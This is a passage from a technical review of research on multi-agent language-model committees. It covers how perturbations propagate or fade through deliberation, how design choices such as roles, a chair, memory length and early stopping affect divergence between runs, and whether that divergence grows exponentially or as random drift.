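| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −7.35 | +7.2 |

The two columns are necessarily almost mirror images, because a reply that does not go to another group stays within the agent's own. The change in the network is therefore mostly the sum of the agents' individual choices, with no sign that the network enlarged it. Another measure, which corrects for how active each group is and how often others respond to it, fell markedly for GPT-5.2 and slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not change significantly for the other two models.

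The design also rules out the feedback that matters most in a committee, because the agents' stances were fixed and reading each other's posts could not change them. Ye and colleagues say they have not established a causal path from the choice of targets to the structure of the network. The simulation shows that a change of format can affect many agents at once and remain visible in the total, but not that exchange between agents amplifies the effect.

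### Shifts that persist and shifts that fade

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured how far agents follow a change in the opinions they read. They took 56 human values, such as true friendship and social power, from a standard psychological survey and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about each. A language model scored the agents' answers from 0 to 10, with 10 as the strongest endorsement of the value.

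A target agent read responses from five other agents before answering. The researchers had prompted some of these agents to endorse or reject the value as strongly as possible. Across different mixtures of responses, they fitted the line

y = βx + c,

where x is the average score of the responses that the agent read and y is the score of its own answer. The slope β is the agent's susceptibility. If β is 0.5, raising the average opinion of the others by 2 points raises the agent's own score by 1 point.

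The average susceptibility across all 56 values ranged from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.61 for Gemma-3-27B, with GPT-4o at 0.41 and Qwen3-8B at 0.56. Susceptibility also varied by value within a single model, with Qwen3-8B moving little on friendship and self-discipline but much more on preserving one's public image. Qwen3-8B was more susceptible when the other agents expressed a similar average view in more varied ways, which suggests that a committee with diverse arguments could pass on a shift more readily than one with repetitive arguments.

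Liu and colleagues next arranged Qwen3-8B agents in successive layers of five, with each agent reading every response from the previous layer. They disturbed only the first layer and traced three values, with susceptibilities (β) of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. If each layer follows the previous one with slope β, a fraction βⁿ of the original shift should remain after n layers. After five layers, that is 90, 7 and 0.2 per cent respectively. The results roughly matched these predictions. The shift faded slowly at 0.98, while at 0.28 the agents returned to their usual position within the first few layers.

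In other experiments, the effect on the final outputs also depended on which agent was disturbed. To compare the arrangements, Liu and colleagues divided the change in the final scores by the shift they had tried to induce in the disturbed agent. If they tried to move one agent's score from 4 to 10 and the final score rose from 4 to 5.5, the ratio would be 1.5/6, or 0.25. The ratio was higher when the disturbed agent was central or could reach more of the final agents, and lower when that agent also read many undisturbed responses.

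The researchers also set up a writing task in which one agent planned a text, another drafted it and a third revised it. They gave only the planner an instruction that favoured a particular value. The resulting shift shrank by at most 0.11 points between the planner and the reviser, for both values they tested. This is to be expected, since each agent's job was to carry out or polish the previous agent's work. It suggests that shifts can last longer when agents build on each other's work than when each gives its own view.

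In this linear description, a shift can grow only if β is above 1. None of the model averages or traced values reached that level, so these shifts persisted or faded, which fits the stabilising view better than the amplification view. But Liu and colleagues induced extreme opinions, and a group that dampens large shifts can still amplify small ones. In the simplified majority model, where the balance of opinion m becomes tanh(2m) in the next round, moving a group from unanimous support for B to unanimous support for A changes the next balance from −0.96 to 0.96. The average slope over that range is 0.96, which suggests mild attenuation, but the slope near an even split is 2.

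Liu and colleagues found approximately linear responses, so agents may have no such steep region when they express values. A steep region is more likely when agents must choose between options they find almost equally good, as in the policy scenarios of Shimao and colleagues. Exchange can therefore increase or reduce a model's sensitivity, depending on the model, the task and the perturbation. For policy committees, the one-shot baseline makes amplification plausible, but determining how much of the sensitivity comes from exchange would require a matched group of isolated agents.

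## Which committee designs raise or lower divergence

Designers can change how the agents in a policy committee exchange messages and check whether runs diverge less, although nobody has isolated the effect of the exchange itself. Shimao and colleagues varied the agents' roles, the mix of models and the length of the agents' memory. They repeated identical briefs on commercial models at temperature 0, so their results concern instability between reruns, not sensitivity to rewording.

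### Roles and model mix

Four committees deliberated on the health-financing brief, HL-01. Two each consisted of five copies of GPT-4.1-mini. The other two each combined GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. One committee of each type had no roles. The other had a chair to synthesise the discussion and four members with mandates for welfare, rights, equity and security. There are 20 runs of each committee, except the one-model committee with roles, which has 19.

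The table gives the divergence slopes, with the growth in average distance that each implies between rounds 3 and 20:

| | No roles | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.0221 (1.5 times) | 0.0541 (2.5 times) |
| Mixed models | 0.0947 (5.0 times) | 0.0519 (2.4 times) |

Assigning roles more than doubled the slope when the agents all used one model, but cut it by 45 per cent when the models were mixed. If the effects of roles and mixing had been additive, the mixed committee with roles would have had a slope of 0.1267, well over twice the actual figure.

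The mandates may override the models' own leanings. Five copies of one model have little to disagree about without different mandates. Five different models may disagree from the start, and a mandate could hold each to a steadier position. The two committees with roles have almost the same slope, which would make sense if the mandates mattered more than the models. But the slope measures only growth in divergence, so the mixed committee with roles could also have a lower slope because its runs were already far apart in round 3. Shimao and colleagues report the interaction but don't establish its cause.

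Some of the pattern may be chance. On the immigration brief, two nearly equivalent temperature settings gave slopes that differed by 0.044. The effects of roles on the health brief are no larger than that (0.032 upwards and 0.043 downwards). Only the effect of mixing models without roles, 0.073, is clearly larger.

Even that effect may not come from diversity, because mixing replaced four GPT-4.1-mini agents with other models, which might be less stable on their own. On the immigration brief, committees of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents had about twice the slope of committees of GPT-4.1 agents. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run a single-model committee of each model on the health brief. They would also have to rotate the roles, because Claude always had the welfare mandate and Gemini always had the rights mandate.

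Shimao and colleagues say that, across all 12 scenarios, the one-model committee without roles usually diverged least. The supplement to the first version of their paper gives weaker support for this. In one-model committees, adding roles raised the slope in only six of the 12 scenarios, so the committee without roles had the lowest slope in at most half of them. The data do show that more diversity does not always mean more divergence.

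### The chair

To find out which role mattered most, Shimao and colleagues deleted one mandate at a time but kept the agent on the committee. On the health brief, deleting the chair's mandate lowered the slope most, while deleting any other had almost no effect or raised it. They repeated the chair test on immigration, climate, online speech and AI governance. Estimated divergence was lower without the chair's mandate on all five topics, a result with a 1 in 32 chance of occurring if the mandate had no effect. However, only two of the five confidence intervals in the first version of the study exclude zero.

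The largest change was on the immigration brief:

| | With the chair's mandate | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence slope | 0.0838 | 0.0304 |
| Flip rate | 0.45 | 0 |
| Median time to a majority | 2 rounds | 16 rounds |

With only the chair's mandate removed, all 20 runs on this brief reached the same decision. Removing all five mandates, which left the committee with no roles, had the same effect.

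A chair can pass on a small difference because the other agents may treat its summary as the state of the discussion. If five agents have equal influence, a rise of 0.04 in one agent's support for single-payer moves the average by only 0.008. If every agent gives half its weight to the chair, the same rise in the chair's support moves the average by 0.02.

Summarising can also enlarge the difference. If support is 41 per cent for one option and 40 for another, a chair may write that the committee is leaning towards the first. A shift of two points could lead the chair to write the opposite, and the other agents would read a clear preference instead of a near-tie. The supplement reports that the chair changed its preferred option more often than any other member, which fits this account because an agent that follows the current lead will switch whenever the lead changes.

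The decisions may have varied because majorities formed early. With a chair, a majority usually formed by round 2, when the agents had exchanged few arguments and an accident in an early message could still decide which option led. Without the chair's mandate, the majority favored the same option every time, but in about half the runs it didn't form until round 16 or later. That delay would have made the committee a poor choice under a tight deadline.

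### Shorter memories

Each agent normally reads the last 15 arguments. When Shimao and colleagues cut this window to 3, the slope fell in all four scenarios they tested: health financing, climate, online speech and AI governance. Cutting it to 1 lowered the slope in both scenarios they tried, immigration and climate.

One proposed explanation is that small differences grow because agents keep reusing earlier arguments. With a window of 15 and five agents speaking in turn, an argument appears in the next 15 prompts, so every agent reads it three times. Each agent that repeats the argument's theme also adds a new copy to the window. With a window of 3, only the next three speakers read the argument, once each, and with a window of 1, only the next speaker does. A shorter window therefore gives an altered phrase fewer chances to influence the agents before it disappears.

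The token experiment by Shimao and Khern-am-nuai fits this mechanism, because the effect of an altered message depended on how later agents used it. But they used only one committee design, so they did not test whether a shorter window would have stopped the change from spreading.

Another possible explanation is that a short memory window lowers the slope by reducing deliberation. Agents that see little of the discussion come closer to answering the brief afresh in every round, which gives the committee little opportunity to diverge. If so, a short window may remove good arguments along with accidental ones.

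Shortening the window also changes whose arguments each agent reads. When agents take turns in a fixed order, a window of 3 always contains the arguments of the same three of the other four members. An agent never reads the fourth member's arguments or its own earlier ones. With a window of 1, the committee becomes a ring in which each agent reads only one neighbour's arguments. Preferences can still spread through the shared table, but the lower slope could come from the missing links between agents as much as from the missing history.

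To distinguish these explanations, researchers could keep the prompts equally long but replace the 12 oldest arguments with 12 fixed ones, identical in every run. If the slope still fell, reuse of the committee's own arguments would be the likely cause, since the agents would still have plenty to consider. A random speaking order would restore the missing links. The test is also worth repeating with reworded briefs under exact replay. A shorter window makes the brief a larger part of what each agent reads, so it might make reruns steadier but increase sensitivity to the brief's wording.

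### Who reads whom

Parks and Alharthi (2026) compared communication structures in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*. Agents based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used fixed rules to update a number, a letter and a level over 12 steps. In the chain, 12 agents each performed one step. In the star, four agents proposed each update and a central judge combined the proposals. In the mesh, four agents criticised one another's proposals and then voted.

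The researchers changed the number in the input by 15 and measured how far the final number moved, with 100 trials per condition. They also added up the errors over all 12 steps:

| Structure | Average change in the final number | Average total error | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 238 | 2,094 | 9.95 |
| Mesh | 247 | 1,241 | 13.00 |
| Star | 444 | 1,184 | 28.61 |

The star's final number moved most, which would fit the finding that a chair raises divergence. Parks and Alharthi relate this to the condition number of the matrix

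M = (I − γP)⁻¹ = I + γP + γ²P² + …

Each row of P gives the weights that one agent places on the others. P² covers influence through one intermediary, P³ through two, and so on. The factor γ, set at 0.9, discounts the longer routes. The condition number is the largest factor by which M can stretch a disturbance, divided by the smallest. It is high for the star because every outer agent takes its information from the centre.

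A designer can calculate the condition number before running anything, so it would be a useful warning if it were reliable. The evidence is thin, as Parks and Alharthi acknowledge. The condition number ranked the three structures correctly, but a random ranking would do so one time in six. Two other quantities from the same matrix did worse, and one of them ranked the structures' total errors in reverse order.

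The sensitivity measure also has problems. A change of 15 in the number is a real change to the question, so the correct final number should normally change too. The agents ran at a temperature of 0.8, and the measure doesn't subtract the difference that two runs with identical inputs would show. A policy committee with a chair is less centralised than the star, because its members still read one another's arguments.

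More links also expose more agents to any one message. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), a claim started with one agent. An average of 0.67 neighbours adopted it when that agent had two neighbours, and 1.67 when it had five, which is one third in both cases. The share stayed constant because the agents were shown a rule about which sources to trust and followed it in all 420 decisions. Agents that must judge arguments for themselves may respond differently when several neighbours repeat the same claim.

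### Independent votes before discussion

In the policy experiments, agents speak in turn from the beginning, so a chance variation in the first message can affect all of them. Having the agents vote first, without seeing one another's answers, would prevent this. It should help most when the agents make different errors, since averaging identical votes has no effect.

Whether the committee sees those votes could matter just as much. If it does, a narrow first majority may attract the remaining agents, as it usually did in the three-agent debates of *Who Convinced Whom?*. If the votes stay secret, they can serve as a check on the discussion. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), which simulates a jury, recommends checking whether a panel's final votes track its first ones, which would suggest that deliberation had little effect. The same records would help show where sensitivity arises. If the first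 votes agree across 20 rewordings but the final ones do not, the instability arose after the first vote.

No study appears to have directly tested whether independent first votes reduce divergence. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) begins with independent answers and then limits the agents' memory, but it does this in every condition to compare leadership styles. The closest evidence comes from the exact-replay study, where one-shot votes were often less fragile than decisions after 20 rounds, but those votes replaced the discussion rather than preceding it.

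### Stopping when opinions settle

A committee that stops earlier has fewer rounds in which its runs can diverge. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, let seven agents debate questions with known answers for up to ten rounds. After each round, they counted how many agents were right on each question, fitted a distribution to the counts, and measured the largest gap between its cumulative form and that of the previous round's distribution. The debates stopped once this gap had stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row, which happened after two to eight rounds, depending on the model and the test. Stopping early lowered accuracy by at most 1.03 percentage points compared with running all ten rounds.

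A policy committee could not use this rule as it stands, because nobody can count correct answers to a question about health financing. The rule also tracks a whole set of questions, so if one committee switches from right to wrong while another switches from wrong to right, the distribution stays the same even though two decisions have changed.

A committee may settle on different opinions in different runs. Hu and colleagues found on one test that by round 2 the agents tended to be either all right or all wrong. On the immigration brief, the committee with a chair usually had a majority by round 2, but its decisions varied from run to run. If those early majorities held, stopping at round 2 would have saved 18 rounds, but the decisions would have varied just as much.

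Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested a rule that can stop each debate separately. After every round, a judge model gives the agents' agreement a score s between 0 and 1, and the software adds

ln(f₁(s)/f₀(s))

to a running total. Here f₁ and f₀ are the probability densities of that score in debates that have usefully converged and in debates that have not. For error rates of 5 per cent, the debate stops when the total rises above 2.94 or falls below −2.94. In Morandi's worked example, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate at once, while a score near 0.55 adds almost nothing.

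On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rule ended debates after an average of 1.01 rounds. Accuracy was 97.0 per cent, compared with 99.0 per cent for five rounds, and the rule used about a quarter as many model calls. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 99.5 per cent of the debates ran to the limit of eight rounds. The agents agreed about as strongly on wrong answers as on right ones, so the judge's scores gave almost no information about which answers were right. A policy committee could face the same difficulty, since unanimity in one run is weak evidence of what the next run would decide.

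A committee can also decline to decide. In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026), the committee acts only once a lower bound on its reliability is high enough, and otherwise defers. The user sets the acceptable probability of acting wrongly, β, and the method divides it into

β = δ + α + ε.

δ allows for statistical failure, ε for features of the debate that the method's description of it misses, and α for the remaining risk. If β is 0.10, δ is 0.02 and ε is 0.03, then α is 0.05, and the committee may act only when the bound reaches 95 per cent. For policy questions, one could replace correctness with agreement across rewordings and pass fragile cases to a person, but someone would first have to show that an estimate made during one discussion predicts that agreement.

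Choosing when to stop a debate may not improve the answer much by itself. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trained a moderator that stops the debate and chooses the final answer. With Llama-3.1-8B agents on StrategyQA, the full method reached 72.0 per cent accuracy. A moderator that only decided when to stop reached 66.2 or 66.8 per cent, depending on the method used to choose the answer. These studies of stopping measure accuracy and cost, so any effect of stopping on divergence between runs remains an inference.

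### Borrowing from the control of chaos

Shimao and colleagues suggest treating stability as a control problem. Researchers who control chaos in physical systems use small, well-timed nudges to keep a system near a motion it would otherwise leave. Shimao and colleagues propose looking for the smallest effective interventions in a committee, through memory management, moderator design, limits on interaction or adaptive summaries. They have not built a controller that does this.

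In the simplified majority model, the balance of opinion m becomes tanh(2m) in the next round, so a small lead almost doubles. If a moderator subtracts 1.5m inside the function, the next balance is tanh(0.5m), and the lead roughly halves. This takes only a small nudge because the lead is small, but the committee then stays evenly split and never decides anything. To make it settle on an option, the moderator would have to choose a target, which comes close to making the decision. A more suitable aim would be to delay a majority until the agents have examined the main arguments, which may be roughly what deleting the chair's mandate achieved on the immigration brief.

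Late correction can also destabilise a system. Suppose a fact-checker subtracts a fixed fraction of the error it saw one round earlier, starting from an error of 10 in both of the first two rounds. With a fraction of 0.5, the error falls to about 0.6 eight rounds later. With 1.2, the checker overcorrects because it is responding to an outdated error, and the error swings to about −26. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) finds that a simulated system settled when the correction was weaker than a predicted threshold and oscillated when it was stronger. A moderator that reacts to a summary from two rounds ago could have the same problem.

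### Whether a steadier committee decides as well

Shimao and colleagues did not measure how good the decisions were, and their scenarios have no correct answers. They leave accuracy, calibration and the harm from bad decisions for later work. Until someone does that work, a lower slope is not enough reason to prefer a design.

Parks and Alharthi found that low sensitivity and low error can conflict. Their chain was the least sensitive to input changes, but its total error was more than 1.7 times that of the star, which was the most sensitive. In the chain, each agent passed its error to the next, while the star and the mesh could average out some of the errors at every step. The problems with their sensitivity measure also apply to this result, but the difference in error does not depend on that measure.

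Discussion does not always improve accuracy. Hu and colleagues compared debate with a simple majority vote in 22 combinations of model and test. Debate was more accurate in 15, less accurate in six and equally accurate in one. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on LLMBar, a test of judging how well answers follow instructions, accuracy was 81.83 per cent with debate and 77.75 per cent with the vote. With Llama-3.1-8B on a set of BIG-Bench questions about sport, it was 74.0 per cent with debate and 81.8 per cent with the vote. Many of the differences are small compared with their standard errors, but reducing discussion to gain stability could still lower accuracy on one task and raise it on another.

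A useful test would run each design on questions whose answers are known or will become known, such as forecasts, and record accuracy alongside decision fragility. It should also include briefs in which a relevant fact has changed. If the fiscal cap in the health-financing brief were half as high, a good committee might well choose a different system, but replacing "must choose" with "has to select" should make no difference. A short memory or a weaker chair would be an improvement if it reduced the committee's response to the new wording but not to the new cap.

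## How divergence is measured, and whether it grows exponentially

Most comparisons between committee designs use the divergence slope, which is based on the committee's average preferences. Researchers can also compare the agents' words, the numbers inside the model, or the final decisions. These measures can give different results for the same pair of runs.

### What each measure can detect

Suppose two runs of the health-financing committee start from briefs that differ in one word. The difference first changes the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes while it reads and writes. It may then change a token, the arguments, the stated preferences and finally the vote. Each measure picks up the difference at another point along this route:

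| Measure | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between hidden states | Differences that have not yet changed any text | Whether the text will ever change |
| First differing token | The exact place where two transcripts split | Whether the split matters later |
| Distance between text embeddings | Changes of subject, tone or style | A reversed conclusion in similar language |
| Distance between preferences | Movement towards or away from an option | Changes in reasoning, and shifts too small for the agents to write down |
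| Accumulated preference distance | The total effect of one altered message | When the effect occurred and whether it was growing |
| Changed final decision | The outcome that users care about | Everything that falls short of a new majority |

Hidden states react earliest, but the distances between them are hard to interpret. When Shimao and Khern-am-nuai compared the original brief with reworded versions, the average distance rose from 0.17 at the model's first recorded layer to 6.70 at layer 27. They did not correct for differences in scale between layers, so this roughly fortyfold rise does not measure amplification. They used the distances only to decide where to intervene.

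Jaca and colleagues point out that no standard distance exists for such spaces, and they used several. Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Dynamic time warping stretches or compresses one sequence to match the other before measuring the gap. If two committees make the same shift towards single-payer but one does so two rounds later, a round-by-round comparison shows a large temporary gap, while dynamic time warping shows almost none.

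Agents' text can change a great deal while their positions stay the same. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, applied five measures to the same debates between two or three agents on 50 opinion questions. Depending on the models, agents reported strong agreement in 70.7 to 96.3 per cent of replies when their instructions were friendly, and in 9.5 to 19.3 per cent when the instructions were hostile. An outside model that judged only the text mostly confirmed these reports. Yet the agents ended with the option they had initially chosen in 92.2 to 96.6 per cent of comparisons.

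A coarse measure can also hide a real change. In two-member debates between different models, Qian found that the probability of an agent's chosen option barely moved after a peer's objection, rising by 3.0 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B and falling by 1.3 for Inkling. But when Qwen3.8-27B rated its agreement with its own earlier statement, its most likely answer dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. The option's probability was so close to its maximum that it was a poor measure of weaker commitment. Qian studied changes within debates, not differences between runs, but the two measures could also disagree when comparing two runs of a policy committee.

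Accumulated preference distance is the sum of the gaps between an altered discussion and the original over all later rounds. In the 15 low-margin cases that Shimao and Khern-am-nuai continued to the end, the largest value was 0.810, nearly seven times the median. A single total cannot show whether the gap grew, because two runs that are 0.02 apart for 15 rounds have the same total, 0.30, as two runs that are 0.30 apart for one round and identical afterwards.

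Decisions are easy to count, but there is no natural distance between them. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measure distances between positions on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but when agents choose between labelled answers, the study only counts changes. Preference vectors provide a distance by treating all the options as equally far apart. A complete switch from single-payer to regulated multi-payer then counts as much as one from the public option to regulated multi-payer, even if multi-payer would be much more like the public option than like single-payer in practice.

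### Exponential growth or something slower

Fitting a straight line to the logarithm of a distance gives a positive slope for almost any rising curve, whether or not the growth is exponential. In the first version of their study, Shimao and colleagues nevertheless state that a positive slope indicates exponential divergence.

Suppose the average distance grows as a power of time, D(t) = c·t^b. Then ln D(t) = ln c + b ln t, which is curved when plotted against t. A straight line fitted to ln t over rounds 3 to 20 has a slope of 0.102, so a line fitted to ln D(t) has a slope of 0.102b. That slope is 0.051 if distance grows as the square root of time (b = 0.5) and 0.102 if it grows in proportion to time from round 0 (b = 1).

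Every slope for the health-financing brief therefore has a slower alternative to exponential growth:

| Committee | Fitted slope | Power of time with the same slope |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | t^0.22 |
| One model, roles | 0.0541 | t^0.53 |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | t^0.93 |
| Mixed models, roles | 0.0519 | t^0.51 |

The slopes for the two committees with roles almost exactly match square-root growth. Even the least stable committee has a slope slightly below that of linear growth.

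The shape of the curve can separate these possibilities. Here are two invented committees whose average distance rises from 0.020 to 0.100, one exponentially and one in a straight line:

| Round | 3 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.020 | 0.032 | 0.047 | 0.068 | 0.100 |
| Straight line | 0.020 | 0.044 | 0.062 | 0.081 | 0.100 |

Exponential growth should appear as a straight line when the logarithm of the distance is plotted against time, and slower growth as a curve that flattens. A power law gives a straight line when the logarithm of the distance is plotted against the logarithm of time instead. The two fitted slopes are 0.095 and 0.088, too close to tell apart with 20 runs, but in the middle rounds the straight line is about a third higher.

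Sampling error makes even this comparison difficult. When one-model committees without roles discussed the immigration brief, Shimao and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero at seven of the eight temperatures they tried. A positive slope alone cannot establish exponential growth, and the published slopes do not show which curve fits best.

### New noise in every round

In reruns through a commercial interface, the servers' rounding noise can produce a positive slope even if the discussion shrinks differences. Let x(t) be the gap between two runs in round t, and suppose that

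x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise.

Here a is the factor by which the discussion multiplies an existing gap, and the noise is an independent random difference in each round, with a typical size of 0.01. The runs start identical, so x(0) is zero.

| a | Effect on an existing gap | Typical gap, round 3 | Typical gap, round 20 | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | Shrinks by 8% per round | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
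| 1.00 | Stays the same | 0.017 | 0.045 | 0.051 |
| 1.10 | Grows by 10% per round | 0.019 | 0.145 | 0.114 |

All three slopes are positive. With a = 0.92, the discussion shrinks every difference, but new noise keeps adding to the differences, and it takes many rounds for the shrinkage to balance the noise. The resulting slope of 0.022 is almost the same as the slope Shimao and colleagues measured for the one-model committee without roles.

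A positive slope in reruns is compatible with attenuation. The real committee may not shrink differences, though, since other values of a could also fit if the noise were larger in early rounds or varied with the discussion. To estimate a, researchers would have to introduce a difference of known size and track it separately from the noise.

### A lasting change in the brief

Exact replay removes the servers' noise, but a reworded brief still affects every round. If it pushes the agents' preferences by a constant amount c each time, the gap follows

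x(t+1) = a·x(t) + c.

With a = 1 and c = 0.01, the discussion preserves each push without amplifying it, so the gap grows by 0.01 per round. The fitted slope is 0.102. With a = 0.8, the discussion removes a fifth of the existing gap in every round. The gap still doubles, from 0.024 in round 3 to 0.049 in round 20, because it approaches its limit of 0.05 from below, and the fitted slope is 0.032.

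The positive slopes under exact replay therefore do not show that a small difference would grow by itself if every agent went back to reading the original brief.

### Limits, averages and outliers

Preference vectors can't move apart indefinitely. Suppose the distance between two runs starts at 0.001, doubles every round until it reaches 0.5 in round 9, and then stays there. The true growth rate is ln 2, or 0.69 per round, but the line fitted over rounds 3 to 20 has a slope of only 0.20 because growth has stopped for most of those rounds. If divergence were complete by round 3, the slope would be zero and could be mistaken for stability.

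The preference measure also has a lower limit. If one agent in a committee of five moves 0.01 from one option to another, the smallest step at two decimal places, the average moves by 0.0028. The largest possible distance, √2, is 500 times greater, and the measure can only record growth within that range. It does not detect smaller differences in the text or in the model's internal states.

The average distance can mislead because a single outlying run can raise it sharply. For example, 20 runs might all be 0.01 apart in round 3. By round 20, one run has moved 0.5 away from each of the others, which are still 0.01 apart. Only 19 of the 190 pairs have changed, but the average distance rises from 0.01 to 0.059, which gives a slope of 0.104 from these two rounds. Taking the logarithm of each distance before averaging would give a slope of 0.023.

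Shimao and colleagues average the distances between pairs of runs and then take the logarithm. In the first version of their paper, they call the slope an "annealed instability index", after the physics term for this order of operations. The order is reasonable, partly because the logarithm of a single pair's distance is undefined when the two runs have identical average preferences. But a high slope could mean either that all the runs drifted apart a little or that one run moved far from the rest. Publishing the distances for all the pairs, or at least their median, would show which happened.

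### Why claims must be limited to finite times

A committee under exact replay cannot be chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. Its next message depends only on whose turn it is and what prompt that agent receives. Prompts have a limited length and use a limited set of tokens, so the number of possible prompts is finite. If the discussion continued long enough, the same agent would eventually receive the same prompt again, and the committee would then repeat the same cycle of messages forever.

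With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token argument could take 10^500 forms, so a committee could go 20 million rounds without repeating itself. Still, eventual repetition rules out strict chaos. Lorenz's computer also had a finite number of states, but it approximated continuous equations that do not have this limitation, whereas a committee that passes text between agents does not approximate any such equations.

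The sensible claims are about a stated period and a stated size of difference. A finite-time exponent for one pair of runs is

λ(T) = (1/T) ln(d(T)/d(0)),

where d(0) is the starting distance and T is the number of rounds. It depends on where the committee starts. In the simplified majority model, it is close to 0.69 per round over the first few rounds near an even split, and strongly negative near consensus.

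The growth rate can also vary with the size of the difference. Researchers who study predictability use the finite-size Lyapunov exponent for this, which *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* describes. They measure how long an error of size δ takes to grow by a factor r, and call the average time T_r(δ). The exponent is then

λ(δ) = ln r / T_r(δ).

If a gap of 0.01 between two committees took four rounds to double, the exponent at that size would be 0.17 per round. If a gap of 0.20 took 12 rounds to double, the exponent would be 0.06. A single slope fitted to the whole discussion would combine these two rates. The review *Predictability* also treats finite time, limited resolution and discrete states as cases that need modified measures, and discusses how hard it is to tell chaos from noise.

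The committee researchers accept limits of this kind. The second version of the policy study includes a disclaimer about formal proofs of chaos, and Shimao and Khern-am-nuai write that their token experiment is "not an asymptotic-chaos claim", meaning it does not concern what would happen over unlimited time.

### Debate as random drift

A rival account explains how runs could spread out even if discussion neither amplifies nor attenuates differences. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, developed it to explain why debate seldom improved on a simple majority vote in their tests. In their model, each agent has a list of positive numbers α, one for each possible answer. The agent first draws a set of probabilities at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which has α as its parameters, and then draws an answer using those probabilities. Overall, its chance of giving answer k is

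p(k) = α(k) / Σ α(j).

After each round, each agent counts how many agents gave each answer, including itself, and adds the counts to its α. Suppose five agents all start with α = (6, 4), so each has a 60 per cent chance of choosing answer A. If four choose A and one chooses B, α becomes (10, 5) and the chance rises to 67 per cent. If two choose A, α becomes (8, 7) and the chance falls to 53 per cent. The average chance over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, is still exactly 60 per cent.

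A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its present value. The model is closely related to Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. An unusual early draw permanently changes the odds, but on average later draws neither enlarge nor reverse that change. This corresponds to a = 1 in the noise equation.

The model also implies that divergence slows as α accumulates, because each new set of answers has less influence. When five agents start with α = (6, 4), the typical distance of a run from 60 per cent rises from about 0.10 after three rounds to 0.13 after 20, and the fitted slope is only about 0.011. If the agents start with much larger values of α in the same proportion, the early steps are almost equal in size and the slope approaches 0.051, the maximum for runs that first diverge in round 1.

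Three of the four slopes on the health brief fall below or very near that ceiling. The fourth, 0.0947 for the mixed committee without roles, is well above it, as is the slope of 0.0838 for the one-model committee with roles on the immigration brief. These two are the better candidates for amplification. However, with 20 runs, slopes from nearly equivalent settings have differed by 0.044, which is about how far the larger of these two exceeds the ceiling.

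Choi and colleagues tested the martingale on questions with known answers, using five agents sampling at a temperature of 1.0. The agents' mean accuracy hardly changed over five rounds on most of the tests. With Qwen2.5-7B, it started and ended at 80.2 per cent on professional medicine, but fell steadily from 49.4 to 40.5 per cent on formal logic. As a more direct check, they reran the next round of a formal-logic debate five times from the same point. Starting from mean accuracies of 36.3, 40.0 and 37.1 per cent, the reruns gave expected accuracies of 38.6, 41.0 and 37.9 per cent respectively, so one further round made little difference on average.

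These averages cannot rule out amplification, though. In the simplified majority model, the runs that start at 51 and 49 per cent support end at opposite extremes, but their average is 50 per cent in every round. Mean accuracy could stay flat in the same way if debates strengthened correct majorities on some questions and wrong ones on others. A better test would group debates by how the agents are split at a given round. Committees with 60 per cent support for an answer should still average 60 per cent one round later if discussion is a martingale, and more than that if it amplifies majorities.

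The model's assumptions only partly match a policy committee. Each agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale when identical agents all read one another, but not necessarily when they form a ring. Choi and colleagues give the example of four agents in a ring who all start with α = (1, 1), where only the first answers correctly. After the update, the first agent and its two neighbours have a belief of 2/5 in the correct answer, and the agent opposite has 1/5. That agent's next belief will tend to rise because its neighbours have higher beliefs. The martingale property can also fail in a mixed committee or one with an influential chair. The agents in the model also answer simultaneously rather than in turn.

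Other papers propose further exceptions. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that the proof assumes a finite list of answers and agents that update by counting, and that neither assumption holds for open-ended writing. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that if agents give more weight to confident answers, and confidence correlates with correctness, belief in the right answer rises on average. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) obtains a similar rise when agents learn to criticise the discussion privately before they update. Both effects move agents towards a correct answer, so neither would by itself make runs diverge on a question that has no correct answer.

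Evidence that agents tend to strengthen their existing beliefs would bear more directly on amplification. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether a model's current belief predicts the direction of its next change in belief, which it should not do if beliefs form a martingale. It found that models did entrench their beliefs, but less in debate than in ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and beliefs also changed less in debate. This is some evidence against the idea that discussion is especially prone to magnify an early lead. However, the score measures changes in belief, not the distance between repeated discussions.

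### An experiment that could decide

To distinguish between these accounts, researchers would need to make one change in round 1, remove it immediately and let the committee continue under exact replay. The table of preferences is a convenient place to make the change. After the first agent speaks, the software could move a small amount of the agent's stated support from one option to another and leave its argument alone. When the agent next speaks, in round 2, its new preferences replace the altered entry, so any difference that remains must have passed through the discussion.

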